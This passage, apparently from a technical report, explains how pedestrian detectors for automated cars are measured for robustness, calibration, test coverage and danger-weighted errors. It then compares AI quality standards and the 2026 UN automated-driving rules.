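Calibration concerns a detector's confidence, while robustness concerns whether its answer survives a change in the image. One measure is the radius that Kuwajima and colleagues describe. For an image x and a model f, it is the largest ε for which

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every disturbance δ that changes no pixel by more than ε

For example, suppose a model with two inputs answers "pedestrian" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. If x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the score is 0.6. The most harmful disturbance lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.2, so the radius is 0.2.

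Engineers usually can't calculate the exact radius for a large network, but they can find upper and lower bounds. If a search finds a wrong answer at a disturbance of 0.3, the radius is below 0.3. A mathematical proof that no disturbance up to 0.1 causes a wrong answer shows that the radius is at least 0.1. Testers can also report the share of images for which a search finds a wrong answer, or the average distance to the nearest wrong answer.

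A model can have a large robustness radius for an image it gets wrong, because the radius measures only how much the image can be disturbed before the output changes. For example, a detector that misses a man in a dark raincoat, and still misses him however much noise testers add, has a large radius for that image. The radius is also a poor guide to performance in bad weather. Fog, for instance, changes most pixels at once, by far more than the tiny disturbances in these tests.

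Engineers also measure performance on images with fog, blur or noise, often as a share of performance on clean images. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clean images, 81% in fog, 72% with blur and 27% with noise. On average it keeps (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 67% of its clean-image performance. A second detector that finds 90% in clean images and 60% under each disturbance also keeps 67%, but its worst detection rate is 60%, compared with 27% for the first.

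Quality can also be judged by a system's worst result. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes that performance stay within an "allowed worst-case error" across weather and lighting conditions and under deliberate attacks. The paper strongly recommends this for all four automotive integrity levels, but auditors have to work out the details for each use.

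Simulated fog can be a poor substitute for real fog. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, describe a detector that an earlier team had adapted to fog. On street scenes with computer-generated fog, the adaptation raised the detector's score from 23.4 to 42.3. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on photographs of real fog, the scores differed by only about one point, 20.4 compared with 21.4. They had only 256 cleanly labelled images of real fog, but a 19-point gain should still have been visible.

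### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

No test set contains every kind of weather or road user, so some engineers add a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. The car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a monitor that records which units of a network are active on known data and raises an alarm when a new pattern appears. The adjustment by Beemelmanns and colleagues uses a similar idea. A second model learns which internal features accompanied correct detections during training, and scores each new detection by how typical its features are. These scores fell as the researchers brightened the test images.

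The monitor produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold detects more unfamiliar scenes but also raises more false alarms on familiar ones. The table uses invented error rates for a drive with 100,000 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar images missed | Familiar images that trigger an alarm | Share of alarms that are genuine |
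|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (5%) | 20,000 (20%) | 0.5% |
| Medium | 10 (10%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1.8% |
| High | 40 (40%) | 500 (0.5%) | 10.7% |

At ten images a second, the drive lasts less than three hours. With the medium threshold, the monitor would raise about 30 false alarms a minute, and a driver would soon ignore it. With the high threshold, it would still raise three a minute and would miss 40 of the 100 unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

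Researchers often summarise a monitor by the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one. This figure is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare unfamiliar images are, so it can be very high even when the monitor is unusable in a car.

Unfamiliarity also differs from error, since a detector may handle a new type of bus well and miss a pedestrian in a scene like thousands it trained on. Even conditions that people recognise immediately can be hard to identify automatically. Taylor and colleagues wanted to use a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather, but the methods they tried could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions using the camera alone.

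### What it costs to miss fewer objects

The detector itself involves the same trade-off as the monitor, because it keeps only boxes above a confidence threshold. Taylor and colleagues measured this in real weather with YOLOv8x, a widely used detector that they did not retrain. They set a limit of 20% on the average share of objects missed per image, and used a method called conformal risk control to find a threshold that meets it. If R(τ) is the average share missed in n calibration images at threshold τ, the method picks the highest τ for which

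n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2

With 100 calibration images, R(τ) must be at most 19.2%, which leaves a small margin for chance. The expected share of misses on new images then stays within 20%, provided these images come from the same conditions as the calibration images.

That proviso matters in practice, because a threshold that Taylor and colleagues chose on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought misses back to about 20% in all of them, but the detector then produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 at night, on a different image collection. A car could not brake for that many false alarms at night. Lowering the threshold further would still leave some objects undetected, because the detector drew no box around 11% to 18% of objects, even at almost zero confidence.

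Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the price first. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the engineers would accept to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that is real with probability p costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is cheaper when

1 − p ≤ λp, which means p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the detector should keep every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. Many developers instead pick the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a standard average of the share of boxes that are real and the share of objects found. In this study, that choice implicitly accepts about 1.8 false alarms for each avoided miss, which is few if the missed object is a child.

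The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In real fog, about 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the rule dropped some boxes that it should have kept. The study is a preprint and does not yet combine the rule with a guaranteed limit on misses. It also counts every missed object equally, whether a pedestrian in front of the car or a parked van across the street.

### Have the tests covered enough?

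A good result in fog is weak evidence if testers tried only a few foggy scenes. Measures of test adequacy therefore assess the tests rather than the detector. The most direct measure is coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), the share of its listed conditions that appear in the tests.

The number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly with the number of properties used to describe a scene. If engineers describe each scene by weather, time of day, road type, clothing and what is hiding the pedestrian, with four options for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a method called quantitative projection coverage, which avoids testing them all by considering only a few properties at a time. Taken two at a time, the five properties form 10 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 160 in total. Each test scene covers 10 of these, so a well-chosen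 set of 16 scenes can cover all 160.

Those 16 scenes cover all the pairs but only 1.6% of the full combinations. They might include a dark coat in rain, a dark coat behind a van, and a van in rain, but not a man in a dark coat behind a van in the rain. Engineers can require every combination of three properties, which takes more tests. Some combinations also matter more than others, and CV-HAZOP, the catalogue of hazards for computer vision, suggests weighting each hazard by how critical it is.

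A condition can count as covered after very few tests. If a detector makes no mistakes on 256 independent foggy images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate in fog is still ln(20) / 256 ≈ 1.2%. Coverage figures also leave out any condition that was not listed.

The labels must also be correct, because testers find a model's errors by comparing its output with them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rescored several detectors after correcting the labels in popular image datasets. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, models fine-tuned on the data scored much lower, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of the original labels. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, scores rose slightly.

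### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, since a test cannot find a fault in a line that never runs. Pei and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. A network has units, also called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share that the tests activate:

neuron coverage = units that exceed a threshold t in at least one test / all units

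The analogy is weak, because a network performs much the same calculations for every image, and a fault usually lies in the combined behaviour of many units. In practice the measure is also too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs achieved almost 100% neuron coverage, and that further tests still found faults after coverage was complete.

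Later coverage measures divide each unit's output into ranges or consider combinations of units, which makes them harder to satisfy, but the evidence that they help is weak. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures in 210 combinations of model, dataset, measure and number of tests, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of how many faults the tests find. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient, although the paper was promoting a rival method.

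The main opposing evidence comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). It introduced NLC, a measure that describes the activity of whole layers, and found that NLC was higher for test sets that were more varied and revealed more faults. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), disputes this. NLC has no upper limit, so testers cannot say what share they have covered, and the review argues that it therefore isn't a coverage measure. It also criticises how the 2021 experiments ranked the test sets that NLC was supposed to order.

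On this evidence, a supplier who reports 95% neuron coverage has shown very little about safety, and coverage that high is no reason to stop testing. Low coverage, however, might mean that the tests were too similar.

### Weighting errors by danger

Most of these measures treat all missed pedestrians alike, but missing a person in front of the car is more dangerous than missing one walking away on the far pavement. Engineers can weight each error by how dangerous it is, often using time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres a second is two seconds away.

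If object i has weight w_i, and m_i is 1 when the detector misses it and 0 otherwise, the weighted miss rate is

Σ_i w_i m_i / Σ_i w_i

The table compares two invented detectors on the same 1,000 pedestrians.

| Pedestrians | Number | Weight | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's path, under 2 seconds away | 50 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| In the car's path, 2 to 5 seconds away | 150 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
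| Not on a collision course | 800 | 0.1 | 10 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | | 20 | 40 |

Detector A misses 2% of pedestrians and B misses 4%, but B is clearly better when each miss is weighted by the danger to the pedestrian. A's weighted miss rate is (4 × 20 + 6 × 5 + 10 × 0.1) / 1,830 = 6.1%, while B's is 2.4%, because most of B's misses involve people who were in no danger.

However, the ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, A would be ahead again. The order of the weights is easy to defend, but justifying the values 20 and 5 requires evidence about how often a miss at each distance leads to a crash.

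Recent measures differ in how they choose the weights. *EPSM* (2025) combines how urgently the car needs to detect an object with how severe a collision would be, which depends on speed, age and the type of object. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) checks whether a missed object comes within the car's safety distance and then estimates the speed of impact. For a stationary object, the safety distance must cover at least the reaction time t and the braking at deceleration a:

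d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², this is 10 + 33 = 43 metres.

Time to collision can give too little weight to road users who are not yet on a collision course. A child standing on the kerb would get a low weight, yet could be in front of the car a second later. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises time-based measures for treating only colliding road users as critical, and for needing a threshold to decide who is critical. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates everywhere a road user could reach within physical limits, rather than relying on a single predicted path. This would account for the child, but it could also make nearly everyone on a busy pavement look dangerous.

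Philion and colleagues measured how much the car's planned path changes when the planner receives the detector's output instead of the true positions. Missing a pedestrian far from the road then barely affects the score, and nobody has to choose a weight for that error. But the score also depends on the planner. If the planner wrongly ignores people on the kerb, failing to detect them doesn't change the detector's score.

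### Indicators in operation

Traffic and software keep changing after a car has been tested and sold, so operators can monitor safety performance indicators while the cars are in use. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, used to check a claim in the safety case. For example, the claim might be that the cars detect pedestrians before they are within braking distance. The operator can then count how often a car first detects a pedestrian within that distance. If the count exceeds the limit, the claim may be wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

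Such events are much more common than deaths, so they give an earlier warning than crash statistics. Waymo's engineers, for instance, found the fault with school buses while investigating a rise in cars driving on too early. An operator can also check whether the mix of conditions on the road still matches the test specification.

The limits are hard to set because monthly counts vary by chance. Suppose a fleet normally has four late detections a month, and the operator investigates whenever there are eight or more. If the events occur independently, the count will reach eight by chance in about 5% of months. If the true rate doubles to eight, the operator has only a 55% chance of noticing in the first month. A lower limit would reveal the change sooner but cause more needless investigations.

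An indicator can also count only the failures that are detected. Taylor and colleagues point out that a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. The operator learns that the camera missed a pedestrian only if the lidar detected him, the camera detected him later, or someone reviewed the recording. If all of a fleet's sensors fail in the same conditions, its indicators could be excellent until the first crash.

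### From a threshold to a crash rate

None of these measures can decide whether a detector is good enough until somebody sets a limit, such as a maximum calibration error or the number of false alarms worth one avoided miss. To justify that limit by safety, engineers would have to connect it to crashes. In simplified form,

crashes per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × chance that the detector fails in an encounter × chance that nothing else prevents the crash

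Suppose the target is at most two fatal crashes in 100 million hours, the car meets a dangerous situation once every ten hours, and the other safeguards fail in one case in a hundred. If every resulting crash were fatal, the detector could fail in at most

2 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁵

of encounters, or one in 50,000. If dangerous encounters were ten times as common, the limit would be one in 500,000. The detector's own test results supply none of the other figures in this calculation. Turning misses per image into failures per encounter would also require knowing how long a miss lasts.

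Few studies attempt the connection. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) describes how the safety consultancy exida attempted it for cars that cut in on a motorway. exida started from German motorway statistics, which show about one death per seven million hours of driving, and set a provisional target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for this scenario. It then built a network of probabilities linking traffic conditions, the performance of the automated driving system and the severity of injuries, and simulated many drives.

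The simulated system was far from meeting the target over the full range of traffic conditions, and met it only when exida restricted the most influential conditions. The company therefore suggests that the car monitor factors such as how often and how fast other cars cut in, and hand supervision back to the driver when these factors exceed the assumed range. These limits follow from a stated crash risk, unlike the usual limits on calibration or coverage.

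exida reports an extremely small p-value for the restricted case, below 10⁻³⁴. That says little about real roads, because a computer can repeat a simulation often enough to make almost any difference statistically significant. The result depends on how often each traffic condition occurs, and exida had to estimate this from experience, because car manufacturers had not released their fleet data for publication.

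## What technical standards list as quality

exida had to choose its own crash target before it could set limits for the motorway system. A standard could spare companies that work by naming the properties that matter, how to measure them and what value is good enough. In 2017 Kuwajima and Tanaka saw no basic consensus even on the names. Standards bodies have published several lists since then, which makes it possible to check the claim.

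### The list for ordinary software

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain a general standard for software quality, the ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuARE. It has the form of a tree. At the top are quality models, for example one for the finished product and one for the product in use. In 2019 the product model had eight characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. Most of these branch into narrower sub-characteristics, which have measures with formulas. One measure of functional correctness is

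X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of functions that are incorrect and B the number of functions considered. A program with 50 functions, two of which give wrong results, scores 0.96.

In a 2019 study, Kuwajima and colleagues checked each of the 366 quantities that go into such formulas, like A and B, against the four things that learned components lack. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations. Eight of the problems came from missing requirements, seven from weak robustness, three from lack of interpretability and two from missing design specifications.

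The count of twenty out of 1,464 understates the problem because it gives every quantity the same weight. Functional correctness is among the measures that fail, and it is most of what a buyer of a pedestrian detector wants to know. The measure is hard to apply because "detect pedestrians" could be one function or thousands. The invented detector with 99% accuracy misses 0.5% of pedestrians in most conditions and 5.5% on rainy nights. Suppose a function counts as correct if the detector misses at most 1%.

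| How testers divide the task | Functions within the limit | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Day and night | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Day and night, each fine or rainy | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The detector and the images are the same in all three rows. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) recommends dividing the data by type of pedestrian and weather, with help from experts in each application, and reporting the uncertainty of the results. That makes the measure useful within one project, but suppliers who divide the data differently still can't compare their scores.

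Other measures fail for different reasons. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and Kuwajima and Ishikawa point out that it is constant for a neural network, which has only one path. A test overestimates the mean time between failures if the rare failures don't occur while it is running.

Kuwajima and colleagues blamed poor interpretability for problems with monitoring, diagnosis, and knowing which components affect others. Kuwajima and Ishikawa thought explanation methods could help with monitoring, but found none that engineers could recommend yet. They also compared SQuARE with ethics guidelines from a European Commission expert group, and as a result proposed widening "usability" into "collaboratability", with controllability and explainability among its sub-characteristics. In the same year, Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) acknowledged in *Improving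 Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* that measuring transparency is difficult and that they had not fully solved the problem, so Kuwajima was proposing explainability as a sub-characteristic before he had a satisfactory way to measure it.

### The list for AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 25059, a version of SQuARE for AI, in June 2023. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopted it unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). The 2023 edition remains current. Voting on a draft second edition closed on 12 March 2026, but ISO/IEC still list it as under development, and CEN has scheduled publication for July 2027.

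The draft second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), has nine product characteristics with 46 sub-characteristics. Safety is now a separate characteristic that includes fail-safe behaviour and hazard warnings. Six sub-characteristics are additions for AI: functional adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness, intervenability and environmental sustainability. All but the last were already in the 2023 edition.

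The draft lists controllability, which Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed as a sub-characteristic, but it has transparency where they had proposed explainability. It defines transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information about the AI system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". The substitution matters to safety engineers because a manufacturer can be transparent about a detector that nobody understands. The word "explainability" appears in a note on societal and ethical risks, alongside privacy and labour practices.

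The definitions contain no numbers, and some would be hard to turn into numbers. Robustness is the degree to which a system can keep up its functional correctness "under any circumstances". No camera works in all circumstances, so a tester has to replace the phrase with a list of conditions, and the score will depend on the list. More functional adaptability, the ability to learn from new data or earlier actions, isn't always better, because according to the draft it can make unhelpful outcomes more likely in some systems.

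The standard is voluntary. According to CEN, it is meant to provide consistent terms and a set of characteristics for checking whether requirements are complete. A team developing an emergency brake could use it to notice that they had forgotten to specify how an operator intervenes, but the standard does not set how quickly the operator must be able to intervene.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) first published its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020. The guideline separates qualities that users experience from qualities that developers can work on directly, and explainability is in neither group. The first group consists of risk avoidance, performance and fairness, to which later editions add privacy and security. The second includes how well the data cover each relevant case, whether the mix of cases in the data matches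 the mix in use, and how correct and stable the trained model is.

Under the AIST guideline, developers set a required level for each quality in the first group according to how serious a failure would be. That level determines how thorough their work on the second group has to be. Because effort depends on potential harm, the guideline is closer to safety engineering than a plain list of qualities is. But the levels mainly grade the work, such as how carefully developers analyse and document the cases their data must cover. They don't specify how often a system may fail to detect pedestrians, for example, and the guideline is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it.

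### The specification for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is narrower and more useful for cars. It covers AI in series-production vehicles, and adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

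Its central idea is the cause-and-effect chain that Priyadershi and colleagues started from when they scored explanation methods. Developers use the chain to find safety requirements and ways to reduce the risk. The table applies the chain to the example of the man in the raincoat, using invented details.

| Link in the chain | Example | What engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The training images include few dark coats in rain | Collect more such images |
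| Triggering condition | A man in a dark coat steps out on a wet night | Restrict the car to lit streets in rain |
| Error in the component's output | The detector draws no box around him | Compare the camera with lidar |
| Effect on the vehicle | The planned path runs through him | Add an independent emergency brake |

In such a chain, a property counts as quality if it breaks a link, and that is a reason to measure it. The SQuARE lists don't give such reasons. The ISO document also describes a life cycle for datasets, with its own safety analysis, requirements, verification and maintenance. This addresses missing requirements, the largest group of problems that Kuwajima and colleagues found. It also fills a gap they saw in SQuARE, whose data quality model covered the data inside a product, such as a customer's address, but not training and test data.

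A two-page annex to the specification discusses safety-related properties of AI systems. ISO intends these properties to support a convincing argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They are selected from the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, an AI terminology standard whose full list includes robustness, controllability, predictability, transparency and explainability. Like the specification's other seven annexes, this one is informative, so a company can conform to the specification without following it.

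Explanation methods also appear as tools that a developer could try. In its list of safety measures for training, ISO's draft of August 2024 has headings for saliency maps (also called heat maps) and interpretable internal features, alongside many other options, including calibration and the tuning of training settings.

The specification has a section on metrics and how to design thresholds, and an annex of common performance metrics. But ISO explains in the introduction that it can't give detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk, because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. That is a fair reason in 2024, but without such requirements, each project has to argue for its own limits and a certifier has to judge every argument from scratch.

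ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia, which publishes ISO's project data, lists two preliminary projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned, which suggests that the committee had considered splitting the document in two. It is not yet clear what will replace the 2024 text, so a manufacturer that builds its safety case on it will probably have to rework parts of that case.

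### Functional safety across industries

Much of the framework in ISO/PAS 8800 comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries. The report classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on the task, for instance whether the AI performs a safety function itself. The technology class depends on how far developers can use existing safety standards to show that the AI is safe enough. Those standards are sufficient for Class I, which might include a small model that engineers can analyse completely. A large pedestrian detector would fall into a higher class, where developers need further evidence.

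The report discusses the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several properties that affect risk, along with the complexity of the environment and resistance to malicious inputs. This gives explainability a clearer place than it has in ISO/IEC 25059. The report contains only guidance, which a successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn into requirements.

UL 4600, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers the whole vehicle. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. A company that follows it writes a safety case and checks it against long lists of things developers tend to forget, from unusual road users to maintenance errors. The company must also define safety performance indicators, such as the count of late detections described earlier, and monitor them in use. The standard sets no pass or fail criteria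 for the product's safety performance. Explanations can be part of the evidence, but the company has to justify including them.

### Grades of transparency

The engineering association IEEE comes closest to grading explanations. Its standard IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels concern documents and training material. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

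A tester can check whether a car has such a function, so these levels are more definite than anything on transparency in ISO/IEC 25059. But the standard that defines the levels does not specify which one a particular product needs. The levels for users also rise with the amount of explanation, and driving experiments such as the one by Wang and colleagues give little reason to think that more explanation is safer.

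Reaching level 3 also does not prove much about fidelity. IEEE's definition of transparency includes honesty and relevance to the causes of an action, so a made-up reason should not qualify. But someone has to check whether the reason is made up, and for an end-to-end network that requires experiments like those Manalu and colleagues ran on driving models.

### A guide to choosing explanations

In September 2025, ISO and IEC published a document devoted to explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It starts with the people who need explanations and distinguishes ten groups, including users, developers, system integrators, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people whom a decision affects. A pedestrian would be an AI subject of an automated car and, unlike the others on the list, would have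 no chance to read an explanation before the car acts.

The document then sorts explanations by several properties. A reader can start from the need, such as how expert the audience is and how complete the explanation has to be. Other headings concern form (a number, a picture, a text or an example) and technical limits, for instance whether a method works only on one type of model. The methods themselves fall into four families:

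- Empirical analysis studies the model's results, for example by measuring its errors on narrow groups of inputs or removing a part and testing again.
- Post-hoc methods, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, analyse a trained model.
- Inherently interpretable components can be read directly.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanations into the design, for instance through intermediate steps or additional outputs.

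The first family is so broad that an engineer who reports a detector's miss rate separately for rainy nights counts as using an explainability method. This is defensible, since the figure gives people some information about when the detector fails. But it also means that a supplier could claim to have "applied explainability methods" without explaining any decision.

The fourth family has separate headings for processing based on a rationale and for a rationale generated as an additional output. This distinction matters for driving models with reasoning traces, where researchers have been trying to tell whether the text guides the vehicle's path or merely accompanies it.

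An annex covers concerns and limitations, and in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft its headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security, privacy and information overload. Most of these are ways a person can misuse or misread an explanation. No heading covers explanations that fail to match the model, although fidelity tests suggest that this problem is at least as serious.

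The draft does define a related property, behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is weaker than fidelity to the system's reasons. For example, the explanation "The car brakes when a pedestrian is on the crossing" would have perfect behavioural accuracy on any set of scenes in which the car ahead also brakes for the pedestrian, even if the system were responding only to the brake lights of the car ahead.

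According to its published scope, ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods and gives guidance on where they apply. Its introduction says the list is not exhaustive. Its table of contents has no heading for acceptance criteria, but it does include a section on evaluating explanations, which can help a supplier decide what to test. A supplier that needs an acceptance criterion for a safety case should expect to set and defend its own.

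### The lists side by side

| Document | What it names as quality | Place of explainability | Binding? | Metric or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuARE, as of 2019 | Eight product characteristics, including reliability and usability | None; proposed as an addition in 2019 | Voluntary | Formulas, but no general pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023; new edition in draft) | SQuARE plus robustness, transparency, controllability and others | Behind transparency; in a note in the draft | Voluntary | Definitions without numbers |
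| AIST guideline | Risk avoidance, performance, fairness, privacy, security; qualities of data and model | Not a named quality | Voluntary | Levels of effort |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024; marked for revision) | Safety-related properties that support a safety argument | Supporting technique | Voluntary | Common metrics; each project sets thresholds |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Properties that affect functional safety | Named together with transparency | Guidance only | No general threshold |
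| UL 4600 | A complete safety case for the product | Possible evidence | Voluntary | Company sets its own indicators |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Transparency to several audiences | Part of transparency | Voluntary | Levels 0 to 5, but no required level for a given product |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Explainability | The subject itself | Voluntary | No acceptance criterion in its scope or headings |

These documents are voluntary, but a carmaker can write any of them into a supplier's contract, and a court or regulator may treat them as a sign of good practice. A law can also refer to a standard.

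### Why the lists differ

Some of the differences between the standards are reasonable. ISO/IEC 25059 applies to a bank's credit model as well as a car, so it includes societal and ethical risks that have little to do with collisions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only harm from vehicles. The standards also cover different parts of the product. Calibration error is a property of a detector, controllability is a property of the system around it, and a safety case under UL 4600 covers the finished vehicle, including its maintenance and operators. A single list for all of these would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one reader.

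The information a system should provide also depends on the audience. An investigator needs a record of what the software decided, while a driver needs to know within a second or two whether to brake. IEEE sets separate levels of transparency for each audience. ISO/IEC 25059 groups them all as "relevant stakeholders", so two companies could both report good transparency after informing entirely different people.

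Other differences arise because some properties conflict. Developers who want good coverage under the AIST guideline need plenty of images of rare conditions, but those images make the dataset less like the mix of conditions that cars encounter on the road. ISO/IEC's draft on explainability notes that disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security or privacy. A car that keeps learning after sale may become better suited to its city, but every change weakens the test evidence behind its safety case. In the ventilator study by Jia and colleagues, the most accurate model was one that nobody could interpret. A committee can list both conflicting properties without deciding between them, which leaves the choice to the developer.

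The most serious obstacle is that nobody has shown how much most of these properties reduce the risk of a crash. exida had to simulate many drives to make that connection for a single motorway scenario. Without that connection, a common threshold would be arbitrary, and a bad one could draw effort away from the conditions in which people get hurt.

### Agreement on names

Standards bodies now agree on more names for quality measures than Kuwajima and Tanaka could find in 2017, so their claim is largely out of date as far as names are concerned. ISO/IEC 25059, the AIST guideline and ISO/IEC TR 5469 all include robustness or a closely related quality. Data quality is prominent in the AIST guideline and ISO/PAS 8800, and ISO and IEC are extending their older data quality model to AI in a separate series. Most of the lists include some form of transparency.

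The documents use the same names for different ideas. Suppose a detector misses a man in a dark raincoat however much noise testers add to the image. If robustness means how large a disturbance leaves the output unchanged, the detector is very robust for that image. It isn't robust at all by the radius that Kuwajima and colleagues describe, within which the model has to answer correctly. Under the definition in the draft of ISO/IEC 25059, it isn't robust if it finds the same man in images taken in dry weather, because its correctness has fallen with the conditions. The documents agree even less on explainability. One specification is devoted entirely to it, another document places it alongside transparency, and a third treats it as a training aid.

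The lack of a common threshold for learned components is less serious given that conventional software doesn't have one either. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for software it prescribes methods of working and testing, not a failure rate. Engineers who test conventional software do, however, share measures of how thorough their tests are, such as the proportion of a program's branches that have been run, and ISO 26262 recommends stricter measures for more dangerous functions. Neuron coverage was an attempt to give neural networks an equivalent, but it turned out to be a poor guide to faults. A supplier who reports robustness or explainability today still has to choose the measure and persuade the certifier that it was the right one.

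## Rules for road vehicles

Like technical standards, the newest international rules for automated driving mostly leave suppliers to choose and defend their own measures of quality. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted these rules in two texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is largely similar, but also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

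The vote did not make either text binding on manufacturers. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the Regulation to governments as a draft and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter expected wait of roughly a month before the rules took force. The Global Technical Regulation has no legal force in a country until that country's government writes it into national law.

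### What a manufacturer has to show

In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. This is according to the session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that publishes and summarises UN documents on vehicles.

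The law firm Sidley sets out the duties in the January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Accounts of the adopted version name the same main duties. A manufacturer has to:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for safety from development to use on the road, with regular independent audits.
2. Describe the operational design domain (ODD), including its geographical limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.
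3. Write a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
4. Support the safety case with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
5. Monitor the vehicles after sale, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use them to update the list of hazards.
6. Fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety-related data.

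The authority reviews this evidence, and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

In the case of the man in the dark raincoat, the manufacturer would first have to state whether the car drives at night in the rain. If it does, the safety case has to cover pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans in those conditions. The manufacturer could test this with simulated rain, but a June 2026 amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires it to document each simulator's coverage and limits. This requirement is useful because a detector's gains in artificial fog can almost vanish in real fog, as Taylor and colleagues found.

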